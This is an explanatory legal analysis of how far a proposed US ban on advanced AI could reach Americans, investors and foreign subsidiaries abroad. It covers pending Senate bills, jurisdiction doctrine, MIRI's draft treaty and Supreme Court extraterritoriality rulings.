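# How far a US ban on advanced AI could reach citizens, capital and foreign subsidiaries abroad

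## What it means for a national ban to apply abroad

A national ban normally binds people and companies inside the country that enacts it. Some laws, such as US laws on sanctions, bribery and tax, also cover conduct abroad, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. The United States has no law against developing the most advanced AI, though members of Congress have introduced bills that would create one. If Congress passed such a ban without mentioning conduct abroad, US courts would presume that it applied only at home, and an American company could lawfully do the banned work in London.

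### Work that would stay lawful

The leading US AI companies already have research staff, subsidiaries, data centres and investors in other countries. Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, is the clearest case. The company behind the brand, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is British. It was incorporated in September 2010 and has a registered address in London (Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*). DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows turnover of £1,325 million, which other companies in the Google group paid for research and development. A second British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, owns all of DeepMind Technologies, and Google's American parent, Alphabet Inc., ultimately controls both.

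However, London matters less to Google than it used to. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Google's chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu had moved to California within the previous year, and oversight of Gemini moved with him (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). So even a domestic ban would probably cover the people who now direct Gemini. It would not cover researchers in London, and Google could in principle move leadership of the work back there.

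OpenAI is also growing in London. Its UK subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and reported research costs of £117.8 million, up from £48.2 million a year earlier, which it charges to its parent (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had taken London offices for 800 people, about four times its headcount there. Some of these people sell software rather than build models, so how much of their work a ban would forbid if it applied abroad depends on how its drafters define development.

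Computing capacity is moving abroad too. In Abu Dhabi, G42, an Emirati AI firm, is building a one-gigawatt computing cluster called Stargate UAE with Oracle, Nvidia, OpenAI and other partners. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the first 200 megawatts were due to come online this year. Its sources expected the Emirati authorities to spread the rest of the planned five-gigawatt campus across several sites because of the war with Iran. Gulf money may also go to the US. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A US ban would not oblige those funds to stop backing AI development, and they could invest in a laboratory in another country instead.

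### The three powers of a state

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for particular people or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try cases. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to arrest, search, seize or otherwise compel people.

Congress could make it a crime for an American engineer at a British company in London to help train a banned model, because she is a US citizen. But American criminal procedure requires a defendant to be present when a trial begins, so a federal court could try her only once she was in the United States. FBI agents could not arrest her in London without British consent, so the British authorities would have to arrest and extradite her. Most extradition treaties allow this only if the conduct is a crime in both countries.

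The first power extends further than the third because two countries' laws can apply to the same person, but only one country has police authority in a given place. An engineer in Britain can be subject to both British and American law, and she can often obey both. An American officer who seized her there would be displacing British authority on British soil. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in 1927 in the *Lotus* case, after a French steamer sank a Turkish ship on the high seas. The court found that Turkey had broken no rule of international law by prosecuting the French officer of the watch. Turkey could do so only because he had sailed on to Constantinople, where Turkish police could arrest him.

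Enforcing a ban that applies broadly abroad would therefore depend on its targets' remaining ties to the United States. The engineer may want to visit her parents in Ohio, or may hold shares through an American broker. Alphabet has its headquarters in California. A British researcher with no property in the United States and no plans to visit the country has much less to fear, even if Congress names him in the statute.

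### Accepted grounds for rules about conduct abroad

International law lets a state make rules for a person or conduct only if the state has some real connection to them. The usual American guide to these connections is the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018), by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Restatements summarise the law and have no legal force of their own, but courts often rely on them.

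Territory, the least disputed ground for jurisdiction, lets a state make rules for people, property and conduct inside its borders. The effects ground lets it regulate "conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory", wherever the conduct happens. That wording comes from the Fourth Restatement, as reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, part of an open legal casebook. Nationality covers what a state's own citizens and companies do abroad. Protection covers certain acts that foreigners abroad direct against the state's security, such as spying or forging its currency. All four grounds also appear in the previous edition, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*. Two further grounds, harm to a state's own nationals and a few universal crimes such as piracy, have little to do with developing AI.

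Nationality is the firmest of these grounds for applying an AI ban to work outside the United States. The effects ground is weaker, even though supporters of a ban fear harm that would cross borders, because a ban on development is meant to act before the harm happens. A model still in training in London has not yet done anything in the United States. The Third Restatement's text covered conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect, but the Fourth's main text has only "has". Even under the older wording, a company that trains a model in order to sell it does not intend a catastrophe. The protective ground is weak for a similar reason, since the developer is not directing anything against the United States. A US government convinced that the danger was extreme would no doubt argue both grounds, and other governments might accept the argument if they shared the fear. Nationality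 does not depend on agreement about the danger, because it requires only that the engineer be American.

These are limits in international law, and Congress can override them in US law. The Fourth Restatement's contents list (The ALI Adviser, 2024) places American practice in sections 402 to 406 and starts customary international law at section 407. Under section 406, US courts interpret a statute to avoid conflict with international law where they fairly can, but apply it even if they cannot. The Third Restatement made every ground for jurisdiction subject to a separate section on reasonableness, whereas the Fourth includes reasonableness among the American rules for interpreting statutes. A judge who thought a ban's reach into Britain excessive could therefore read vague wording narrowly, but could not strike out clear wording for that reason.

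### US persons, foreign branches and foreign subsidiaries

Statutes that rest on nationality usually bind a "US person". Most define the term as a citizen or permanent resident wherever located, an entity organised under US law including its foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. The definition varies by statute, and small differences affect who is covered. An Indian citizen on a work visa at a San Francisco laboratory is typically a US person while she is there and stops being one when she moves to Toronto. A colleague with a green card who makes the same move remains a US person for as long as he keeps his permanent residence.

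For companies, the main dividing line runs between a branch and a subsidiary. A simple group might look like this:

```
Parent Inc. (Delaware company)        US person
 |
 +-- Paris office                     US person:
 |   (foreign branch)                 legally part of Parent Inc.
 |
 +-- London Ltd                       not a US person:
     (foreign subsidiary,             a separate company
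     wholly owned by Parent Inc.)     under UK law
```

The Paris office is legally part of Parent Inc., so when its engineers train a model, Parent Inc. is training it. A ban that binds Parent Inc. therefore covers the office too. London Ltd is a separate company that signs its own leases, owns its own property and employs its own staff. Parent Inc. only owns its shares. A ban on "US persons" does not cover London Ltd unless Congress extends it to foreign companies that Americans own or control. The ban still binds any American engineer or director at London Ltd personally, and it binds Parent Inc. in whatever it does for its subsidiary, such as sending it money or model code.

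International law also treats a company as distinct from its owners. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1970 judgment in *Barcelona Traction*. Barcelona Traction, Light and Power was incorporated in Canada and had its registered office there, but its business was in Spain, where a court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who said that the Spanish authorities' treatment of the company had ruined their investment. The International Court rejected Belgium's claim. It reasoned that domestic law creates corporations, so international law has to look to domestic law for the respective rights of a company and its shareholders. It concluded that any wrong had been done to the company, and that only Canada, as the state of incorporation and registered office, could ordinarily bring the claim, whoever owned the shares.

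By that test DeepMind Technologies is British, although Alphabet controls it. The judgment has limited force against a US ban, because the judges were deciding which state may bring a claim for a company and did not have to decide which states may regulate it. A British government could cite the case to support an objection that Congress was legislating for a British company, but the case would not stop Congress from ordering Alphabet, an American company, to use its control over DeepMind.

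DeepMind's accounts also suggest that a ban on the American parents alone would do much to stop the London company's work in practice. The company, DeepMind Technologies, gets its turnover from the rest of the group, and Google LLC has given written assurances of financial support. Other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce, so whether a ban covered the employer would depend on which company that was. At the end of 2024 its tangible assets had a book value of £176,000, all of it furniture and fixtures, so almost all the computers its researchers use must belong to someone else. If Google had to stop paying and supplying it, DeepMind Technologies would be legally free to carry on but would have no customer and hardly any equipment. The work could still continue outside the ban if a foreign investor provided money and computing power and the researchers who were not US persons went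 to work for that investor.

### Rules that follow people and rules that follow goods

A government can attach a rule to a product as well as to nationality. US export controls on advanced AI chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs, attach mainly to the chip. They apply when a seller ships it from the United States, and they can apply again when a foreign owner sends it on to a third country, even if no American takes part in the second transfer.

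Rules on US persons and rules on US goods would reach different parts of Stargate UAE. A ban on US persons would bind Oracle, OpenAI and any American engineers on the site, but not G42, which leads the project and is not a US person. Chip controls do give Washington leverage over G42. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology. That leverage lasts only as long as the project needs American hardware. If an American researcher joined a foreign laboratory that used Chinese chips, a rule on US persons would still apply to the researcher, but a rule on US goods would not.

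Whether a ban could reach citizens, capital and foreign subsidiaries depends on rules that follow persons. These overlap somewhat with rules that follow goods, because BIS also restricts what US persons may do to support certain foreign projects, even when no American goods are involved.

### What can be known without a ban to study

No US ban on advanced AI has been in force, so any judgement about its reach has to rely on other evidence. The texts of proposed bans are the most direct evidence of what legislators intend, but Congress may rewrite or drop a bill. Court rulings in fields such as securities and antitrust show how judges handle statutes that apply or might apply abroad.

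The nearest existing models for a ban that follows Americans abroad are the BIS rule on US persons and the Treasury's outbound rule. The outbound rule, in effect since 2 January 2025, prohibits some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and requires investors to report others. It is aimed at China, so allied governments have had little reason to resist it. A ban that closed a laboratory in London would give Britain a reason to resist, and earlier disputes over US sanctions and antitrust law are a better guide to how such a conflict might go.

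The evidence on compliance is more limited. Enforcement records list the people and companies that US authorities caught, but don't show how many they missed. Researchers have also studied how scientists, investors and firms move when governments change taxes, visas or controls, but those measures were usually milder than a ban on the work itself.

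## What proposed AI bans say about conduct abroad

Three bills in the current Congress show how American legislators have approached AI work in other countries. None has become law, and all three will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but later bills may reuse their wording. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in September 2026.

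That bill, S. 5493, would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, defines this as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 training operations, a figure that also appears in the Treasury's outbound rule. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

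Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a list of other AI laws, and would restrict exports of AI hardware in the meantime.

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the third bill, S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would bar Americans from AI research in or with China. The bill does not specifically target advanced AI. Its definition of AI has no compute threshold and includes any automated process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could describe ordinary business software. But it covers Americans abroad in much more detail than the sponsors' summary of S. 5493 does.

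| | S. 5493 (Sanders and Casar) | S. 4214 (Sanders) | S. 321 (Hawley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Any "person or entity" | Builders of AI data centres; suppliers of AI hardware | US persons |
| Where | No place named in the sponsors' summary | No place named for construction; hardware rules cover countries without comparable laws | In China, or anywhere if the work is for or with a Chinese institution |
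| Controlled foreign companies | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary | No special rule; hardware limits apply whoever owns the buyer | Covered as US persons |
| Funding | Banned for systems with certain dangerous traits | Private funding not restricted | Holdings in, and loans to, some Chinese AI companies banned |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | None of its own | For research, fines of up to $100 million for entities and $1 million for individuals |

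### Who the bills bind, and where

The summary of S. 5493 contains no definition of a US person and no provision on conduct outside the United States, though a one-page summary can easily leave out such details. If the enacted text also did not specify where it applies, the presumption that a US law applies only within the United States would limit even a phrase as broad as "person or entity".

The sponsors want to prevent the development of superintelligence "anywhere in the world". According to their summary, the bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to that end. The new department would also have to work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These provisions instruct officials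 and do not prohibit an American engineer in London from doing anything. In her defence, her lawyer might cite them to argue that Congress had chosen to deal with development abroad through diplomacy and export controls.

Hawley's bill, S. 321, addresses conduct abroad much more explicitly. It would prohibit a US person from intentionally conducting AI research or development within China, which the bill defines to include Hong Kong and Macau. It would also prohibit a US person from doing such work for or with a Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. The second prohibition has no geographical limit, so it would appear to cover an American in London who wrote a machine-learning paper with a colleague at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Sending research information to China, or receiving it from there, would be a separate offence.

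However, the bill's definition of a US person contains a drafting mistake. One clause covers a person who is a "protected individual" under immigration law, wherever located or employed, "and" an alien admitted as a lawful permanent resident. Protected individuals include citizens, refugees and most permanent residents. Because of the "and", a person has to meet both conditions. Read literally, the clause therefore covers most permanent residents but no citizens, since a citizen is not an alien.

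The mistake probably would not exempt citizens, because the bill also borrows a definition from the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992 that covers any US citizen or permanent resident. But that definition lacks the words "wherever located", which appear in Hawley's bill only in the faulty clause, so a defence lawyer could argue that it does not cover the American in London. The argument would fail for a client who had worked in Beijing, because the bill defines the offence as taking place in China. Hawley could fix the clause by changing "and" to "or".

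The moratorium in S. 4214 applies regardless of nationality and specifies no location, so read literally it would forbid construction even in Abu Dhabi. A court would almost certainly limit it to the United States, because courts presume that federal statutes apply only domestically and because the conditions for lifting the moratorium are domestic, such as sharing AI wealth with "the people of the United States".

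### Foreign companies under American control

Hawley's definition of a US person ends with "a person or corporation controlled by" anyone else it covers. London Ltd, the British subsidiary in the earlier example, would therefore be a US person. Its British engineers would not be US persons, but the US government could fine the company for what they did on its behalf.

S. 321 defines control of a company using the test from the regulations for screening foreign investment into the United States. Under that test, someone controls a company if they have the power, used or not, to decide important matters for it. The test sets no minimum shareholding, and a large minority stake can be enough if it carries the necessary voting or board rights.

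The status also passes down a chain of ownership. If Parent Inc. controls London Ltd, and London Ltd controls a company in Singapore, all three are US persons. The chain can also start with an individual, such as an American living in Paris who controls a French start-up with no other American investors and no American offices or customers. The start-up would be a US person because of its owner's citizenship, and it could not work on AI with a Chinese university even if French law allowed it.

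S. 4214 also refers to companies under common control, but only in its test for whether connected buildings form a single data centre. That wording does not extend the moratorium to foreign subsidiaries.

The charter requirement in S. 5493 could affect foreign companies indirectly. If Congress gave the new department the power, the department could make Alphabet's charter depend on what the company's subsidiaries did in London. As Stan describes it, the requirement would also apply to selling advanced AI, so a French developer would have a commercial reason to accept the department's conditions only if it wanted American customers.

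### Money sent abroad

The sponsors' summary of S. 5493 refers only to developing and deploying superintelligence, but the bill's text goes further. According to Reason, it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call, include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Reason article, which opposes the bill, argues that the sponsors have described today's models as having some of these traits. If so, the funding ban would apply to the leading laboratories from the start.

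The word "fund" could give a ban some reach abroad even if Congress wrote nothing about foreign conduct. A New York pension fund that wires money to a London laboratory makes the payment from the United States. A court might treat that payment as a domestic violation, depending on how it decided where the offence took place, even though the training run in London would remain lawful.

DeepMind Technologies depends on payments from the rest of Google, so a funding ban that covered payments from California could hurt it nearly as much as a direct ban. Alphabet's obvious response would be to pay DeepMind from a foreign subsidiary's earnings. Congress could prevent this by extending the funding ban to controlled foreign companies, or by forbidding American parents to direct or approve such payments.

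A separate section of S. 321 would restrict financial ties to Chinese companies that do AI research or sell products based on it. Starting a year after the bill became law, no US person could knowingly hold or manage an interest in such a company, or lend to it, if the company also helps put civilian technology to military use, assists surveillance or is implicated in human rights abuses.

Since this section covers holding as well as buying, American investors would have to sell the stakes they already owned. It also covers indirect holdings and derivatives that copy a company's returns. The section uses the same definition of a US person as the research ban, so an American bank could not avoid it by lending through a London subsidiary it controlled. But American investors could keep investing in laboratories in Britain, France or the Emirates, unless those laboratories fell within the bill's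 Chinese categories.

### Penalties

Individuals who violate S. 5493 would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. An investor could therefore commit a crime by paying for a training run while knowing that the laboratory's next model might well automate AI research, even if the investor didn't want it to have that ability.

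Dissolution is a much greater threat to Alphabet than to DeepMind Technologies. American courts can wind up an American company, but DeepMind Technologies exists under British law and would survive an American order dissolving its parent. Alphabet's shares in its foreign subsidiaries would then be among the assets for sale. Unless the US government controlled the sale, a foreign buyer could acquire DeepMind Technologies and try to keep its researchers, which would work against the sponsors' aims.

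Under S. 321, a company that broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $100 million and lose its federal licences, contracts and grants. An individual would face a fine of up to $1 million. The government could also sue for a civil fine of the same size, plus three times its losses. The ban would be part of the federal criminal code but would carry no prison term. For permanent residents, the immigration consequences could be worse than the fine, because the bill would classify the offence as an aggravated felony, which makes a foreigner convicted of it deportable.

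The section on holdings and loans takes its penalties from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. An investor who deliberately kept shares in a forbidden Chinese AI company could therefore go to prison, while an engineer who moved to Beijing to build that company's models would face only fines under the research ban. The engineer could still go to prison if she took American technology with her, because that would break the bill's separate export ban.

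### Withholding hardware

Section 4 of S. 4214 would put pressure on foreign developers by requiring the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in AI data centres or large-scale AI work. The block would apply to every country without laws comparable to those the bill would require in the United States. It would also cover shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. G42, the Emirati company leading Stargate UAE, and OpenAI's operations there would both lose access to new American hardware.

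Few countries, if any, would qualify for an exemption. A country's laws would have to provide for government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the wealth it creates, let communities reject data centres and ensure that those built create union jobs. Neither Britain nor the United States has such a set of laws. Unless the Commerce Department read "comparable" very loosely, the bill would cut off AI hardware to most of the world on the day it took effect.

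An embargo on that scale would make it harder for American companies to escape the moratorium by building abroad. But foreign laboratories could keep using the chips they already had. American engineers could join those laboratories and American investors could fund them, since the bill restricts neither. Over time, customers in the Gulf and elsewhere would have a strong reason to buy Chinese hardware.

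### China and countries that stay out

Even a ban that applied to every American abroad would leave Chinese companies free to develop advanced AI with their own staff, money and chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that a national ban would therefore give China the lead.

This objection is serious even for someone who thinks superintelligence is extremely dangerous. A US ban would stop the developers that American regulators and courts can most easily supervise, and leave the work to companies that answer to the Chinese government. Americans would still face the danger, and Washington would have less expertise and less to offer in negotiations. If the danger turned out to be exaggerated, the US would have given up economic and military advantages for nothing. Applying the ban abroad could make this worse by also taking American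 researchers and money away from laboratories in allied countries, leaving China with fewer rivals.

President Trump also describes AI as a race. In September he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Some industry leaders are more open to a pause, but only a shared one. According to the findings in S. 4214, Demis Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has taken a similar position.

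The objection is weaker if the United States is far ahead. Trump also said that it was leading China "by a lot". If so, the country would not lose its lead as soon as a ban began, and the government could use that time to seek an agreement. Chinese developers might also slow down without new American models to learn from. But nobody knows how long the lead would last, and it could end sooner if the ban drove researchers and companies to other countries.

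The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, agrees that a ban in one country would not be enough. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each party would ban research that brings superintelligence closer and training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 5493. Each party would have to enforce these bans on people and companies under its jurisdiction and let other parties verify how it uses its AI chips.

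If Britain joined the treaty, the American engineer in London would be subject to a British ban, and it would matter much less whether the American ban applied to her there. If she moved to a country outside the treaty, American law might be the only law against her work. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by requiring each party to apply its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they act. That duty covers only natural persons, so an AI treaty that copied it would still need a separate rule for foreign subsidiaries.

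MIRI's draft agreement addresses the China objection by making China a leading member and relying on verification rather than trust. Members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, the draft would allow members to sabotage the project or, in the extreme case, destroy its hardware by force. The case for this plan is that few companies can make advanced chips, so a small country outside the coalition could not easily replace a supply that the United States, China and their partners had cut off.

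The plan is much less convincing if China stays out, since the coalition would then be trying to coerce a nuclear power that makes its own chips. The treaty proposal concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Chip controls would also do little about research into training methods that need less computing power, because researchers can do some of it on modest equipment. This is one reason the draft restricts research as well as large training runs.

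## Court rulings on when a US statute applies abroad

Suppose Congress passed a law saying "no person may develop superintelligence" without specifying where it applied. Federal agents then arrest the American engineer who works in London when she flies home. Her lawyer could argue that Congress did not apply the ban to work in Britain, that it lacked the constitutional power to do so, and that the prosecution would deny her due process. A judge would normally consider the wording first, because the case ends if the ban does not cover work in London.

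### Why "no person" would not be enough

Federal courts use a two-step test from the Supreme Court's *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016). A judge first looks for a clear sign in the statute that Congress meant it to apply abroad. If there is one, the statute applies abroad as far as its terms allow. Otherwise, the judge asks whether the conduct that matters most to the provision took place in the United States, which would make the case domestic.

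In that case the European Community accused RJR Nabisco, an American cigarette maker, of laundering drug money through cigarette sales. It sued under RICO, a racketeering law that punishes patterns of other crimes listed in the statute. RICO doesn't say in general whether it covers conduct abroad, but some of the listed crimes do apply there. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) explains that one of these, the money laundering statute, expressly covers US nationals acting outside the United States. All seven justices who took part agreed that RICO's criminal provisions therefore applied abroad to the same extent as the listed crimes.

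So Congress does not have to use a set form of words. But in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023), the Supreme Court majority said that statutes rarely apply abroad without an express statement. It repeated an earlier ruling that generic words such as "any" and "every" do not overcome the presumption against applying US statutes abroad. It also held that US trademark law does not overcome the presumption merely by defining commerce as all the commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate. The phrase "no person" is just as generic, and would almost certainly fail the first step.

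The Supreme Court has told judges to find an instruction in the statute before applying it abroad, rather than guess what Congress wanted. Prosecutors might argue that Congress must have wanted to stop a model trained in London as well as one trained in California, because both endanger Ohio equally. That inference is sensible, but it would not replace an instruction in the statute. The presumption against applying US statutes abroad would hold even if Britain had no objection, since it applies whether or not American and foreign law conflict.

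A statement elsewhere in the law that the United States aims to prevent superintelligence everywhere would help a little in showing that the ban applies abroad, because judges may look at context. However, they apply the test to each provision separately, so a section controlling the transfer of chips between foreign countries would not make a ban on development in another section apply abroad.

The Supreme Court turned to the presumption again in *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado* (June 2026), a case about asylum seekers whom US officers had stopped on the Mexican side of the border. The Court held, six to three, that a person still standing in Mexico has not arrived "in the United States". The majority relied mainly on ordinary meaning and on the different wording of other immigration provisions, but added that the presumption would have decided the question anyway. Its use of the presumption to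 choose between two readings of a phrase makes vague drafting riskier. If it were unclear whether "develop" included supervising a foreign team by video call, a court would have a reason to prefer the reading that limited the law to conduct in the United States.

### Code from London, servers in Texas, money from New York

AI work often crosses borders, so many cases would depend on the second step. Suppose British engineers at London Ltd write the training code in London and run it on rented servers in Texas, and a New York fund pays for the project. Whether they have broken American law depends on which of these acts the ban is about.

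In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), investors who had bought their shares in Australia sued over an alleged fraud involving deceptive conduct in Florida. The Supreme Court decided that the relevant part of securities law focused on purchases and sales, so the case was foreign despite the conduct in Florida.

In *Abitron*, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment sued a former distributor and related foreign parties for selling copies under its brand, mostly in Europe. A jury awarded it about $96 million for sales around the world. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. Five justices held that trademark law applied only where the infringing "use in commerce" was itself in the United States. The other four would have applied it even to conduct entirely abroad if that conduct was likely to confuse American consumers.

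The majority also explained how to identify the relevant conduct. If Congress makes people liable for a specific action, courts should look at where that action took place. Under an AI ban, the answer would depend on how the statute defines "develop". If it means a training run above a certain number of operations, the relevant action takes place where the chips are. The London engineers would then have committed an offence in Texas without leaving Britain. Similarly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023), the wire fraud statute covers wire communications within the United States even if someone abroad starts them.

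The same definition would leave a large gap if the places were reversed. If engineers in San Francisco designed a model and trained it in Abu Dhabi, the case would be foreign however much work they did in California. Congress could close this gap by also banning research and design for such a model. A lawyer for the London engineers would then argue that their design work was foreign, but the training run in Texas would still be a domestic offence.

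A ban on developing advanced AI would not directly cover the New York fund, which pays someone else to develop it. Prosecutors could charge the fund with aiding the Texas training run. The same charge would fail for a run in Abu Dhabi if the ban did not apply there, because aiding an act is a crime only if the act itself is. A separate ban on funding would change the result, because it would forbid the payment, which the fund makes from New York. In *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018), the Court treated a patent claim as domestic because the infringing act, supplying components from the United States, happened there, even though the company that sued had lost profits abroad.

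The table gives the likely results if each ban contained no wording about place.

| Code, training and payment | Ban on large training runs | Ban on research and design | Ban on funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, Texas, New York | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| San Francisco, Abu Dhabi, New York | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| London, Abu Dhabi, New York | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
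| London, Abu Dhabi, London | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A company might split a run of 10^25 operations between Texas and Norway so that neither site exceeded the threshold alone. The Supreme Court has not settled how judges should treat such a case, so the drafters should count all the operations in a run, wherever they take place.

The *Abitron* majority's reasoning requires relevant conduct in the United States as well as a domestic concern. Supporters of a ban therefore could not establish that any dangerous training run is a domestic matter just by arguing that the ban's real concern is catastrophe in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog criticises the ruling because a test based on conduct may exclude cases that Congress wanted to cover when its aim was to prevent harmful effects. But even the four justices in the minority might not have helped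 the government because, as with the effects ground in international law, the harm has not happened yet.

### Older cases about citizens and crimes against the government

Prosecutors would probably turn next to *United States v. Bowman* (1922), in which the Supreme Court applied a criminal law abroad although Congress had not mentioned conduct there. The case involved a steamship that the US government owned through a company called the Fleet Corporation. According to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bowman*, the ship's American master and engineer conspired on board to defraud the company by charging it for fuel oil that the ship never took on at Rio de Janeiro.

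The Court reasoned that Congress had passed the fraud law to protect the government itself, and that people could easily commit this kind of fraud on the high seas or in foreign ports. Limiting the law to American soil would have left ships like the Dio unprotected. By contrast, the justices would have expected Congress to say so if it wanted a law against crimes against private people, such as murder and robbery, to apply abroad. They put off deciding what to do about a British defendant who had not been caught.

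An AI ban looks more like a law against murder than a law against defrauding the Fleet Corporation, because it protects the public at large. The government could answer that a superintelligence might overthrow it along with everyone else. But that argument stretches *Bowman* a long way, because almost any serious crime threatens the government if it becomes bad enough, so the exception would cover most of the criminal law.

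Lower courts used to read *Bowman* broadly, but newer Supreme Court rulings have made it less secure. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Court implicitly criticized *Bowman* in *RJR Nabisco*, and questions whether the justices still consider it good law. They have not overruled it, and lower courts disagree about closely related cases. In 2012 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied the law against killing US officers and employees to an attempted shooting in Afghanistan. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit refused to apply the same law to the murder of a US agent in Mexico. Since judges disagree even about attacks on federal officers, an engineer who writes code for a private company in London has a strong case that *Bowman* does not cover her.

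Two other old cases involving American citizens are better evidence of how far Congress can extend its laws abroad than of how far it has done so. Harry Blackmer, an oil executive living in Paris, ignored a court's orders to come home and testify in a trial connected with the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld his fines for contempt, reasoning that as a citizen he still owed obedience to American law. But Congress had passed a statute specifically about calling citizens back from abroad as witnesses, and the engineer's prosecutors would have no such wording to rely on.

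In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the Court upheld a Florida man's conviction under a state law against using diving equipment to collect sponges. He had been diving several miles off the coast, and the Court did not settle whether he was inside Florida's waters. It reasoned that the United States may govern its citizens on the high seas, and even in foreign countries, if it does not infringe the rights of other nations, and that a state may do something similar at sea. No other country governed the waters where Skiriotes was diving. Work in London is subject to British law, so the case gives little support for applying a US ban there if Congress did not mention such work.

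One historical argument would treat citizens more strictly. In a brief for the Constitutional Accountability Center in *Al Otro Lado*, Wydra, Gorod and Ghosh (2026) argued that the presumption mainly serves to keep statutes within the authority of the United States. Since a country has authority over its own citizens abroad, a court that accepted this view might apply generic wording to the engineer but not to her British colleagues. But the brief was written in support of asylum seekers, and its side lost. Under current doctrine, courts look at where people act and make no general exception for Americans.

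### Congress's power over Americans abroad

If Congress did write the ban to apply abroad, the engineer's lawyer would have to challenge Congress's power to do that. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, and no clause mentions a general power over citizens in other countries. An AI ban would rest mainly on the Foreign Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate "commerce with foreign Nations".

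Appeals courts disagree about how far the clause goes. Most of their recent rulings on it concern a law against child sexual abuse abroad, which applies to US citizens and permanent residents who travel in foreign commerce or live in another country. The defendants argued, as the engineer would, that Congress's power over trade does not let it punish an American for anything he does in another country.

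In *United States v. Clark* (2006), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of an American who had travelled to Cambodia and paid for sex with boys. The payment made the question easier, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the majority chose not to decide whether it would have reached the same result without it. Other courts have upheld convictions for unpaid abuse. In *United States v. Clay* (2025), the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of an American who had abused his adopted daughter in Haiti, reasoning that Congress may regulate the channels of foreign commerce, such as the routes by which people travel between countries.

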